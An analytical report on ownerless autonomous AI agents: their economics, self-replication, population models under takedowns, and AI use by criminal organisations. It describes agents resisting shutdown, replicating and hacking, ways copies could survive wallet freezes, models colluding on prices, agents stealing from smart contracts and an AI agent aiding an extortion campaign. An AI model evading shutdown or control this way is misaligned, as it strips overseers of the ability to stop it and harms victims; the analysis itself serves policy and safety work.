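*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by university researchers in the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), warns of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" that nobody can shut down. It adds that agents with very different goals may all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It also asks how anyone could detect and stop such an agent on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party can intervene.

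The survey says that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous. This is consistent with the warning about unstoppable agents because the survey distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following a fixed script, and execution autonomy if outsiders cannot tamper with it or shut it down. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but usually little execution autonomy. A wallet provides neither, and only lets software make payments without asking a person each time. The warning concerns future agents that are capable and also have execution autonomy.

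Self-copying is one way they might get there. The survey cites an experiment in which existing models created a working copy of themselves on the same machine, but it concludes that copying onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". It bases this on *RepliBench*, where the models struggled with identity checks in particular. Newer models would probably do better on the other tasks, but they would still face identity checks, which providers can make stricter.

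#### An agent on Solana

The agent that Suzuki built in 2026 shows how much can remain under human control even when most of the rules are on a blockchain. It ran on the test network of the Solana blockchain, where coins have no value. It is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and it cannot use language. At each step it receives five numbers, updates an internal state and produces five more.

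Suzuki's main aim was to give the agent an identity that nobody could counterfeit. A computer outside the blockchain derives the network's weights from the agent's secret key, and the blockchain stores a hash of them. At every step, this computer runs the network and produces a mathematical proof that it used weights matching the stored hash and started from the previous state. It also signs the result with the agent's key. A program on Solana accepts the step only if the proof and signature are valid. When Suzuki substituted different weights, the program rejected them.

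In a later version, the agent had running costs. At each step, the program deducted 10,000 lamports (a lamport is a billionth of Solana's currency unit) from an account the operator had filled. Over 168 steps, the balance fell from 12 million lamports to 10.32 million. The program stops the agent when the balance reaches 10 million, so the agent had enough left for 32 more steps. When Suzuki drained another agent's account to test this rule, the program blocked that agent's next step. The agent had no income, so the experiment showed how it could run out of money but not how it could support itself.

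On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the programs on Solana, so nobody can now rewrite the agent's rules. But Suzuki lists four conditions the agent needs to keep running, and proposes ways to take three of them out of the operator's control in a future version.

| Condition | Who controls it in the experiment | What could remove that control |
|---|---|---|
| Solana keeps running | The network's operators, who may reset the test network | No remedy proposed |
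| The agent's account stays above the minimum | The operator filled it, but anyone can add money | Income of its own and the ability to spend it |
| A computer runs the network and produces the proofs | The operator | A key held in an enclave, or split among several computers |
| A designated key signs each set of inputs | The operator | A committee of independent signers |

Suzuki assigns the proofs and the signed inputs to the operator. In practice the operator had even more control, because it also provided the agent's money and paid its transaction fees. The operator could halt the agent by switching off one computer, or take it over by copying the secret key. Someone else could add money to the account, but it would be useless if nobody produced the proofs.

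Removing one of these controls would change little as long as another remained. An agent with none of them that could also derive new keys for its offspring would be what Suzuki calls a "self-funding, self-replicating agent", and no single operator could halt it. Suzuki therefore wants a mechanism for suspending an agent by group vote to be in place before anyone gives the agent both an income and the ability to reproduce. Once the programs are frozen and the operator has no special powers left, nobody can add one.

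## Whether an agent can earn enough to pay its costs

An agent that pays its own bills survives only as long as the money lasts. Qu and colleagues express this as a break-even condition:

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

*E*[*R*] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a day or a month. This revenue has to cover the costs of inference, outside tools and data, server and storage rental, and blockchain transaction fees. The last term, *C*<sub>retry</sub>, is the money the agent wastes on failed attempts.

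### A worked example

Suppose an agent does small writing and data jobs for $40 each, and customers pay only for work they accept. The agent runs a downloadable model on a server with one Nvidia H100 processor. The server rents for an assumed $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, and tools, storage and fees add $4 a day. Each job takes three hours, so the agent attempts eight a day at a cost of $8 each.

Each *paid* job costs the agent $8 divided by the success rate. If customers accept 40 per cent of the work, a paid job costs $20, half of the $40 it brings in. At 20 per cent it costs $40, and the agent only breaks even. At 10 per cent it costs $80, including $72 for the nine failures per success.

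Cheaper computing lowers the success rate an agent needs to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues mention MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about $1 an hour to run in certain configurations. Running DeepSeek-R1 on 16 processors would cost $40 an hour at the rent assumed here. The table shows the agent's daily surplus or loss at different success rates, with the rest of the example unchanged.

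| Computing | Total daily cost | 5% success | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 an hour | $28 | −$12 | +$4 | +$36 | +$100 |
| One H100, $2.50 an hour | $64 | −$48 | −$32 | $0 | +$64 |
| Sixteen H100s, $40 an hour | $964 | −$948 | −$932 | −$900 | −$836 |

The large server loses money at every success rate because eight jobs a day leave it mostly idle. It could handle many jobs at once, but at a 20 per cent success rate the agent would have to find about 120 jobs a day to cover the rent. An agent with few customers is better off paying per use for inference from a company that shares its machines among thousands of users.

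The newsletter agent needs a model for only a few minutes a day. If buying inference from a company and running a small server cost $30 a month in total, six subscribers paying $5 each would cover it. If the agent ran its own H100 to avoid depending on an inference company, it would pay $1,800 a month, sixty times as much, and need 360 subscribers.

An agent that only breaks even on average will eventually have a run of bad days long enough to empty its wallet. In the example with one H100 and a 20 per cent success rate, the agent sells nothing on about one day in six. To survive, it needs to earn somewhat more than it spends and keep a reserve, or have somebody top it up.

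### Paid work

The best evidence on whether agents can do paid work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests them on 240 real freelance projects, collected mostly from people who work through the platform Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. Half cost the client $200 or less, but some large commissions raise the average to $632.60. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

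Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, about 1.2 per cent of the $143,991 total, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper work. According to Scale AI's ranking page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. An agent that used its whole allowance would have spent $7,200, more than four times the value of the projects Manus completed successfully.

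Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, all within about eight months of the launch. Part of the gain comes from giving the newer agents a full desktop with professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that kept criticising the work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

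They also had more to spend, up to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If the projects Fable 5 completed paid the average price, it would earn about $100 per attempt, less than its $150 limit. Opus 4.8 would earn about $53, just above its $50 limit. If completed projects paid only about $290 each, as Manus's did, the two agents would earn about $45 and $24 per attempt, and neither would cover its limit. Most projects were meant to stay under these limits, so the true result could be a profit or a loss. Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive tests measure an agent's revenue and costs together, and such tests matter more now that the two are so close.

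A real freelancer also has to find clients and keep them, which would soon become difficult for an agent whose clients rejected five out of six projects. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, and it supplies a complete brief and all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job.

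It could avoid this by taking only work it does well, but agents are poor judges of their own work. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured, so a client who opened the model would presumably want a refund.

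Partial success doesn't help much either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. That is impressive for an assistant whose work somebody checks, but an agent working alone has nobody to finish the rest, and few clients will pay even part of the price for a design they cannot use.

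In the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were not harder for the agents. The agents can take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a professional hours. An agent that specialised in such work could earn far more per attempt than the overall score implies. In the original tests, the agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and collecting data from the web.

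Qu and colleagues also cite a developer who reported that his agent had written more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 from them in a week. That is about ten cents a post, which is very low pay for a human writer, but the inference for a short post can cost well under a cent. The figures are the developer's own, and the money came through a publishing platform, which could change its terms or close the account.

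### Running a business

Freelance work comes one commission at a time, but an agent running a business must remember its prices, stock and debts for months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in Project Vend, an experiment with a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. A Claude model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs, an AI safety company and Anthropic's partner in the experiment, restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesaler.

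In the first phase, in 2025, the shop lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero, which employees could get free from a refrigerator next to the shop. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, an office joke, which it sold for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced an end to its employee discount, but it brought discounts back within days.

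The business did much better with newer models and better tools. By the end of the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a loss had largely disappeared and the business had expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

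The shop had real customers and eventually sold goods for more than they cost, but it was still some way from supporting itself. Anthropic gave the agent no means of paying suppliers, so that a person would check every purchase. Staff also had to rescue it from bad decisions, including a plan to lock in the price of onions months in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. The customers were Anthropic employees, and many enjoyed testing the agent.

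An independent shopkeeping agent would have to pay for its model, its stock and human help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI-related companies, where agents can ask Andon Labs to restock for a fee. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for physical tasks. The newsletter agent would not have to pay for physical stock or restocking.

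#### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, Vending-Bench, which removes the physical work and makes it possible to compare models. In the second edition, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. A third-party summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, adds that the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot.

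Recent models do well at running simulated vending businesses. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a competitive version of the simulation, in which three models ran rival machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models also began to coordinate their prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

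The simulation shows that current models can run a business coherently for a year, which the shopkeeper in the first phase of Project Vend could not do for a month. It is weaker evidence about income, because no real customer pays. A single run also uses 60 to 100 million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word), according to the same summary. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, the year's inference would cost $600 to $1,000, more than the agent's starting capital.

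### Speculators and sponsors

An agent's money may come from customers, from speculators who buy a coin connected with the agent hoping to sell it for more, or from a sponsor who pays to keep the agent running. The agent can buy computing with any of this money, but only customers pay for something they want the agent to keep supplying.

In Spore.fun, the experiment on Phala's network, agents launch coins for speculators to buy and use the proceeds to pay for their computing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* summarises a field study of the experiment, in which some agents survived under market pressure, others did not, and some found ways to exploit the platform's rules. The built-in switch shut down agents whose coins were failing, so their survival depended on the market price. An agent could therefore survive by attracting attention even if it did no useful work, and one that worked well would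 still be shut down if its coin was unpopular.

Qu and colleagues similarly criticize existing agents on blockchains because most depend on a single source of income, usually a coin of this kind. A change in one platform's policy can end that income. The value of an agent's own coins is also easy to exaggerate. An agent with a million coins quoted at one dollar each could not sell them all for a million dollars, because the price would collapse long before it sold the last one.

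A sponsor's gift is more dependable once it has arrived, and it can keep an agent running for a long time. Truth Terminal's $50,000 in Bitcoin, if it kept its value, would run the one-processor agent in the worked example for more than two years without any customers. An agent that fails the break-even condition will eventually stop unless somebody gives it more money, but it may not stop soon.

#### Payments through x402

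For two reasons, the growing total of payments through x402, the protocol that lets software pay for web services, is a poor measure of whether agents earn enough to pay their costs.

- Much of what an agent spends may come from its owner. A company that gives its agent $100 to buy data has created $100 of x402 volume, but the agent has earned nothing.
- Payments on a blockchain need not be sales. Someone with two wallets can send the same $100 back and forth a thousand times and produce $100,000 of recorded volume, at the cost of the transaction fees. A developer testing a new service, or a promoter who wants it to look busy, can do this easily.

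To estimate real trade, an analyst would have to exclude tests, purchases of speculative coins, and transfers between wallets that appear to have the same owner. The remaining total would still measure what sellers received, and most of those sellers may be ordinary companies. To show that an agent supports itself, an analyst would have to find regular payments into the agent's own wallet from many unconnected customers, adding up to more than the agent spends on computing.

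### Theft

An agent can also steal money. Anthropic's December 2025 study of AI agents and smart contracts estimated how much agents could steal by letting models attack copies of real contracts in a simulation. The agents took the equivalent of $4.6 million in simulated thefts from contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended.

That figure overstates what an agent could expect to earn, because all those contracts were already known to be vulnerable. A second test, closer to an agent's real position, used 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found $3,694 to steal, and inference for one of them, GPT-5, cost $3,476. That left $218, or about 6 per cent, before any expense of moving or hiding the money.

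The average return is a poor guide because most contracts yield nothing, while a single large find could pay for an agent's computing for years. Cheaper inference would widen the margin, but contract owners can use the same models to look for flaws before a thief does. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent instructed only to maximise revenue may drift into illegal business if it finds this more profitable. They expect safety training to make this less likely but not to rule it out.

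### Whether one niche is enough

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that an agent without a human sponsor cannot earn enough to cover its costs. They accept this for the near term and think it helps explain why no fully independent agent exists yet. But they argue that an agent only needs to make a profit in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time, and that falling computing costs will make more lines of work profitable.

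Results since the end of 2025 favour the reply. An agent that passed one freelance project in forty had little prospect of covering its costs, but one that passes nearly one in six, and can specialise, may well be able to. The shop in Anthropic's office went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year. It is no longer safe to assume that agents cannot do the work itself.

An agent can spend less on inference by waiting for profitable jobs, but it still has to pay for its server while it waits. To stop paying for the server, it would have to shut down and leave a stored copy for someone or something to restart later. An agent that runs a newsletter with monthly subscribers could not shut down for months at a time.

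Competition is a more serious problem for the niche argument. The prices in the Remote Labor Index are what people charged for the work. If one agent can design an acceptable logo for a few dollars, so can thousands of others that use the same model, and the price of logos will fall towards the cost of producing them. Qu and colleagues themselves expect agents to push down pay for standardised digital work. Most of the competing agents would have owners who could correct mistakes, reassure a doubtful client and add money in a bad month.

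An ownerless agent would have one advantage over them: nobody takes its profits. It could carry on at a margin too thin to interest an owner, as long as it had a reserve for bad days. Among legal services, such agents are therefore most likely to provide small, dull and repetitive ones, such as the newsletter. Even there, their ability to earn enough is still partly a forecast. None of these experiments produced accounts in which payments from independent customers covered an agent's model, server, tools, fees and failures over a sustained period. The newsletter is also most likely to cover its costs when it depends on a company for cheap inference.

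## How far a population of ownerless agents could grow

The survival condition from Qu and colleagues is that new copies start faster than somebody removes old ones. This determines whether a line of copies tends to grow, but not how fast it grows. It also leaves out luck, which matters a great deal while there are only a few copies.

### Growth from a few copies

A birth-death process, a standard mathematical model of populations, covers both. In the simplest version, each copy starts new copies at one constant rate and disappears at another, regardless of what happens to the rest. Suppose that each copy starts 0.20 new copies a week on average, and that hosting companies or the police remove copies at a rate of 0.15 per copy per week. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for real agents.

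The expected population then grows by 5 per cent a week. It doubles in about 14 weeks (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.05) and reaches about thirteen times its original size in a year.

Most lines with a single founder never get that far. Let *q* be the probability that such a line dies out. The first thing that happens to the founder is either a takedown, with probability 0.15/0.35 = 3/7, or a new copy, with probability 4/7. A takedown ends the line. A new copy leaves two agents, each at the head of a line of its own, and both lines have to die out. Therefore

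*q* = 3/7 + (4/7)*q*².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 3/4. When copies start faster than they disappear, the smaller solution is the right one, and it equals the takedown rate divided by the spawn rate. With ten founders, all ten lines have to fail for the population to die out, which has a probability of 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.06.

The average combines two very different outcomes. After a year, about 74 per cent of the lines that started with a single agent have died out, and the surviving lines have around 50 copies each. Anyone who studied only the surviving lines would conclude that agents spread easily.

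| Takedowns per copy per week | Expected population | Chance of dying out, one founder | Chance of dying out, ten founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Doubles in 7 weeks | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.15 | Doubles in 14 weeks | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 0.19 | Doubles in 69 weeks | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | Halves in 7 weeks | 1 | 1 |

If the takedown rate doubles to 0.30, each copy starts an average of two-thirds of a new copy before somebody removes it, so every line eventually dies out, however many founders there were. A population of 1,000 copies would take about 69 weeks to shrink to an expected size of one. Halving the spawn rate instead would also end every line, but the population would shrink half as fast.

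There is little evidence on real spawn rates. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. That conclusion is now old, and a May 2026 paper by Air and colleagues is titled *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Even so, growth has not matched the more dramatic forecasts, and no self-supporting ownerless agent is publicly known yet. In the rogue replication timeline of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, the first self-replicating agents appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November, most of them devoted to earning money. Growing from one agent to 100,000 in that time would require doubling roughly every nine days. At the rates in the example above, the same growth would take more than four years.

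### Agents that help one another

In the example, a copy does equally well whether it has two companions or two thousand. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, drop this assumption. They have in mind agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents, and they suppose that a larger group, by sharing what it discovers, is more likely to succeed. If *N* is the number of agents, it changes in each round of attempts by

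*N* × [*κp*(*N*) − *μ*],

where *p*(*N*) is the chance that the group's joint attempt succeeds, *κ* is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and *μ* is the share of agents lost in each round. The population grows only if *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*. When agents work separately, the chance of success does not depend on their number, so a large population of weak agents shrinks just as a small one does. When they collaborate, there can be a critical size. Ecologists know this as the strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

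In Crawley and Tanaka's numerical example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs to succeed 20 per cent of the time to keep up its numbers. Collaboration helps only slightly, with each doubling of the group cutting the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent, but this is enough for groups of more than about 463 agents to keep up their numbers. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see them die out and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 would too.

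Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a toy, and the figure of 463 is not a forecast. If the share of agents lost in each round doubled, their formula would put the threshold at about 1.7 million. The formula also assumes that agents never run out of computers to break into and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that either assumption may fail, and either failure could halt growth above the threshold. The idea applies less directly to agents that pay for their computing, although newsletter agents could also help one another, for example by sharing the names of hosting companies that ask few questions.

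### Takedowns that reach many copies at once

The low risk of 0.06 for ten founders assumes that they fail independently. If all ten keep their money in the same stablecoin, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the issuer freezes all their wallets early on, the risk that the whole group dies out rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.06, or about 0.25. A hundred founders would be hardly any safer, because the risk could not fall below 0.20. Extra copies protect against the loss of one machine, but they don't help against a shared freeze unless some of them hold their money differently.

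A less drastic shock can also cancel growth. The population in the example grows about thirteenfold in a year, so a yearly event that left fewer than one copy in thirteen running would make it shrink over time.

Payments through x402 show how much infrastructure agents may come to share. Most sellers rely on an intermediary, called a facilitator, to check each payment and submit it to the blockchain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, examined about 119 million transactions and found that Coinbase had handled 77 million of them. Over 93 per cent of 53,576 seller addresses used only one facilitator. Most payments are in a single stablecoin, USDC.

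A shared service can fail without any authority ordering it to stop. Wang and colleagues found security flaws in all 15 facilitators they tested. A flaw at one of the largest let an attacker move the facilitator's own funds. If Coinbase's service went down, many agents that sell through it would lose their income on the same day.

Their data describe sellers in general, most of whom have had no reason to prepare for a takedown. An agent that expected one could register with several facilitators and split its savings between currencies. However, this takes money and effort, and copies of one program tend to make the same choices. They also have the same habits, so a method that detects one copy will probably detect the others.

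### How many agents a market can support

Constant growth also requires a constant supply of new customers. Suppose 1,200 people are willing to pay $5 a month for an automated newsletter, and each newsletter costs $30 a month to run. Together they would pay $6,000 a month, enough to support 200 newsletters with six subscribers each. Each newsletter would then just break even, with nothing left to pay for a new copy.

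The population would stop growing well before 200, because new copies also have to replace those lost. If the spawn rate falls steadily from 0.20 in an empty market to zero at 200 newsletters, growth would stop at 50 newsletters, where the spawn rate equals the takedown rate of 0.15. With a takedown rate of 0.10, the population would settle at 100. Stricter enforcement therefore reduces the number of agents even when it doesn't eliminate them.

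Agents can raise the limit on their population by cutting their costs or finding other work. Qu and colleagues expect profit opportunities to decay, which is one reason they consider adaptation necessary. But copies that all discover the same new opportunity will soon crowd it as well, so a very large population would need many different markets.

The market in which software pays for services is still small. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced payments made through the x402 protocol on Base, one of its two main blockchains, over 280 days up to June 2026. It counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. About 21 per cent of the payments were fictitious, meaning the money went back to the same wallet or circulated in a closed group. Another 64 per cent stayed within clusters of wallets that showed signs of a common origin, such as the same source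 of funds. These payments may not be fraudulent, since a company that manages wallets for its customers can produce the same pattern, but they are not evidence of independent demand.

Ling and colleagues could only narrow the value of genuinely independent trade to between $188,000 and $20.3 million over 280 days, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. If ownerless agents had captured all of it, it would have paid for between 10 and 1,100 agents at $64 a day, the cost of the one-processor agent in the earlier example. The same money could have supported far more newsletters at a dollar a day, but few sellers earn even that. The median recipient in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services had earned $3.96 in total, counting only those who had ever received a payment.

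These figures exclude other blockchains and payment methods, and agents can also sell to people who don't use x402. But they show that the protocol's customers could not yet support a large population of agents.

### Competition with lawful firms

An ownerless agent would also have to compete with companies that use the same models and have much more computing power. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. That is roughly nine times the number that the most generous estimate above would support at $64 a day.

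A company with a profitable agent can also borrow or sell shares to start a thousand copies next week, whereas an ownerless agent has to save up for each one. Fagan points out that property with unclear ownership is hard to sell or use as security for a loan, and that people are reluctant to invest in it. Corporate law also generally requires a company to have humans behind it. Without a company, an agent will have trouble opening a bank account or signing a contract that a large customer would trust. Customers who cannot sue for bad work will expect a lower price.

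The case for large growth rests on costs that ownerless agents avoid. In a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished as *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (2023), Cowen argues that untaxed AI labour would have a large advantage over taxed human labour. He therefore expects owners to release too many agents, perhaps after deducting the cost of building them as a business expense. He thought the problem was probably small in the short run, but he expects it to grow as AI becomes better at doing what people want, presumably because people have less need to own an agent that would reliably serve them anyway.

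Cowen's comparison with human workers exaggerates the untaxed agents' advantage wherever lawful firms may use AI too. A firm pays no wages to its software, so there is no income tax on wages to avoid. Suppose the firm charges $25 for a job that costs it $20. At a 25 per cent tax on profits it owes $1.25, and an untaxed rival with the same costs could undercut it by about that much. Evading sales tax would widen the gap. Low-tax countries might narrow it, and Cowen imagines Estonia or El Salvador letting AI work tax-free or at a 5 per cent rate.

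In risky work, avoiding liability may be worth more than avoiding tax. Fagan describes how a creator could make an agent look like an independent contractor, making it harder for victims of its mistakes to hold the creator responsible. But some of the risk falls on customers. A customer of Fagan's untaxed tax-filing service might have to pay a penalty for a wrong return, and so has much more reason to care who runs it than a newsletter reader does.

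These advantages would help agents with hidden owners most. A hidden owner can start ten copies of an agent instead of one, refill the copies' wallets after a freeze and borrow money in the owner's own name. This removes several handicaps that a truly ownerless agent faces.

Qu and colleagues argue that ownerless agents could matter even if they were rare. They cite early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which began at the fringe and had lasting effects. This is convincing for agents that steal or attack, because one of them can do a lot of damage. But agents that publish honest newsletters would strain an agreement only if they took a noticeable share of the market.

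### How a strict agreement rewards outsiders

An agreement that limits delegation would change whom the outsiders compete with. Suppose a person charges $40 for a job that a lawful firm's AI does for $25. The job costs the firm $20. It costs an ownerless agent $28, because the agent needs another $8 to replace lost copies and make up for customers' distrust. While AI is unrestricted, the agent can't match the firm's price without losing money. If an agreement reserves the work for people, the lawful price rises to $40, and the agent can make $12 on each job or charge much less than its human competitors.

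The effect depends on how strict the limit is. If people have to do a share *x* of the work, and the lawful price rises in proportion from $25 to $40, the agent's surplus is

$25 + $15*x* − $28 = $15*x* − $3.

A mild limit would give outsiders no reason to enter this market, because their gain from entering is negative until people have to do a fifth of the work. A strict limit would give them a good reason to enter. It would also tempt members of the agreement to delegate work secretly, since they too would save more as the limit tightened.

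Higher earnings would also speed up growth, because agents could save for new copies sooner and the market could support more of them. If a strict agreement doubled the spawn rate in the first example to 0.40, governments would have to raise takedowns from 0.15 to more than 0.40 per copy per week to shrink the population. The average copy would then last less than two and a half weeks.

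## What AI changes for criminal organisations

An ownerless agent would have to start with no money or customers. Criminal organisations already have money, members and victims, and they can use AI without waiting for agents that can support themselves. How dangerous this makes them depends partly on whether AI removes the limits that have kept most of them small.

### Why illegal firms tend to stay small

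The economist Peter Reuter explained these limits in *Disorganized Crime* (1983). Illegal firms cannot go to court when a partner cheats them. Anyone they recruit may later inform on them, and growth attracts the police.

Informers alone can limit the size of a gang. Suppose that each member brings in $100,000 a year and has a 5 per cent chance of informing on the others in that year, and that a single informer costs the gang its whole income. A gang of *n* members can then expect to earn

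$100,000 × *n* × 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

The last column of the table shows the same gang if AI lets each member do the work of four people. All the numbers are invented.

| Members | Chance that nobody informs | Expected income without AI | Expected income with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | $387,000 | $1.55 million |
| 10 | 60% | $599,000 | $2.39 million |
| 20 | 36% | $717,000 | $2.87 million |
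| 40 | 13% | $514,000 | $2.06 million |

With or without AI, the gang of 20 earns the most, and the gang of 40 earns less because it is so likely to include an informer. AI therefore gives a gang no reason to recruit more people. But five members with AI can earn more than twice what 20 could earn without it, and they face much less risk of betrayal. On these assumptions, gangs would stay small while the number of their victims grew, although more victims would attract more police.

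Before AI, criminals also got round these limits by buying services from specialists instead of recruiting members. The *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), by the EU's police agency, Europol, describes brokers who launder money for several networks, others who arrange bribes, and hit squads for hire. Some of these specialists grow much as lawful firms do. In October 2024, Angel Drainer, which supplies other criminals with software for emptying cryptocurrency wallets, acquired its large rival Inferno Drainer, according to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026).

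### What software can and cannot replace

Using a chatbot is safer for a gang than recruiting a person, because prosecutors cannot offer it a lighter sentence in return for testimony. But if the gang uses a commercial model, the company that runs it becomes a potential witness. The company can notice the crime, close the account and warn others, and a court may be able to obtain the gang's instructions. Europol reports that fraudsters often rely on public models whose safety rules have been bypassed, and it regards this reliance as a weakness. A gang can avoid depending on a company by running a downloadable model itself. Criminals also sell models without safety rules on the dark web, though the buyer then has to trust the seller.

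AI does much less for crimes that involve physical goods. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who ran a SIM farm, a collection of devices that operate thousands of phone cards at once. According to Europol, their customers used it to create more than 49 million online accounts. Automation had already allowed a small gang to operate at this scale, but the gang still needed at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards. Gangs of this kind send people to buy cards in countries with lax registration rules and then smuggle the cards to the farm. Police can intercept the cards or seize the equipment.

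Europol reports that a Greek network selling counterfeit luxury goods online delivered over 364,000 parcels, earned more than €18 million, and apparently owned two courier companies. A language model could have written the network's advertisements and answered its customers, but somebody still had to pack and deliver the parcels.

AI also does little to solve the problem of trust between criminal partners. Two-thirds of the criminal networks in Europol's 2025 assessment use some form of violence or intimidation, most commonly to settle scores within or between groups. Europol attributes much of the tension to high stakes, distrust and short-lived partnerships. A smart contract could hold a buyer's payment until both sides confirm a delivery, but it could not verify whether the package contains cocaine or flour. Administrators of dark-web markets still disappear with their users' money, even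 though nearly everything except the delivery happens online.

Laundering also still requires people. Gangs use cash-intensive businesses, couriers and money mules (people who pass on criminal money, often young recruits from social media), as well as cryptocurrency. AI can automate some of the transfers, but anyone who wants to buy a house with the proceeds needs a plausible explanation of where the money came from. Even so, Europol estimates that authorities in the EU confiscate only about 2 per cent of criminal proceeds.

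AI therefore helps most with crimes that consist mainly of communication and computer work. Online fraud and data extortion fit this description much better than drug trafficking does, although fraudsters also have to launder what they take.

### What investigators have observed

Europol's latest assessment of internet crime, published on 28 April 2026, covers developments in 2025 (Riehle, 2026, *IOCTA 2026*). Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Fraudsters use AI to write personalised messages in their victims' languages and to impersonate bank staff or police officers. They also use it to write computer code and scripts for their call centres.

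Some scam call centres now use voice bots to make very large numbers of first calls, and people take over when a victim seems promising. This is the clearest example of software replacing recruits. A gang that would have needed dozens of callers, any of whom might have talked to the police, can keep only the few who are good at completing a fraud.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-documented case of an AI agent carrying out a crime for profit. Within about a month, a single criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid. The agent helped break into networks and made some of the decisions about which data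 to take. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

Most of the demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team, which fits the example of the five-member gang. It reports only the sums demanded, not what anyone paid, but a single payment of $75,000 would cover the costs of the one-processor agent in the earlier example for more than three years. Extortion could therefore support an agent far more easily than newsletters or freelance work.

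Anthropic banned the accounts and passed technical information to other organisations. It believes its cases probably reflect how criminals use all the leading models, but it can observe only its own customers, so a criminal who runs a downloadable model would not appear in its reports. It also has an interest in showing that it catches misuse.

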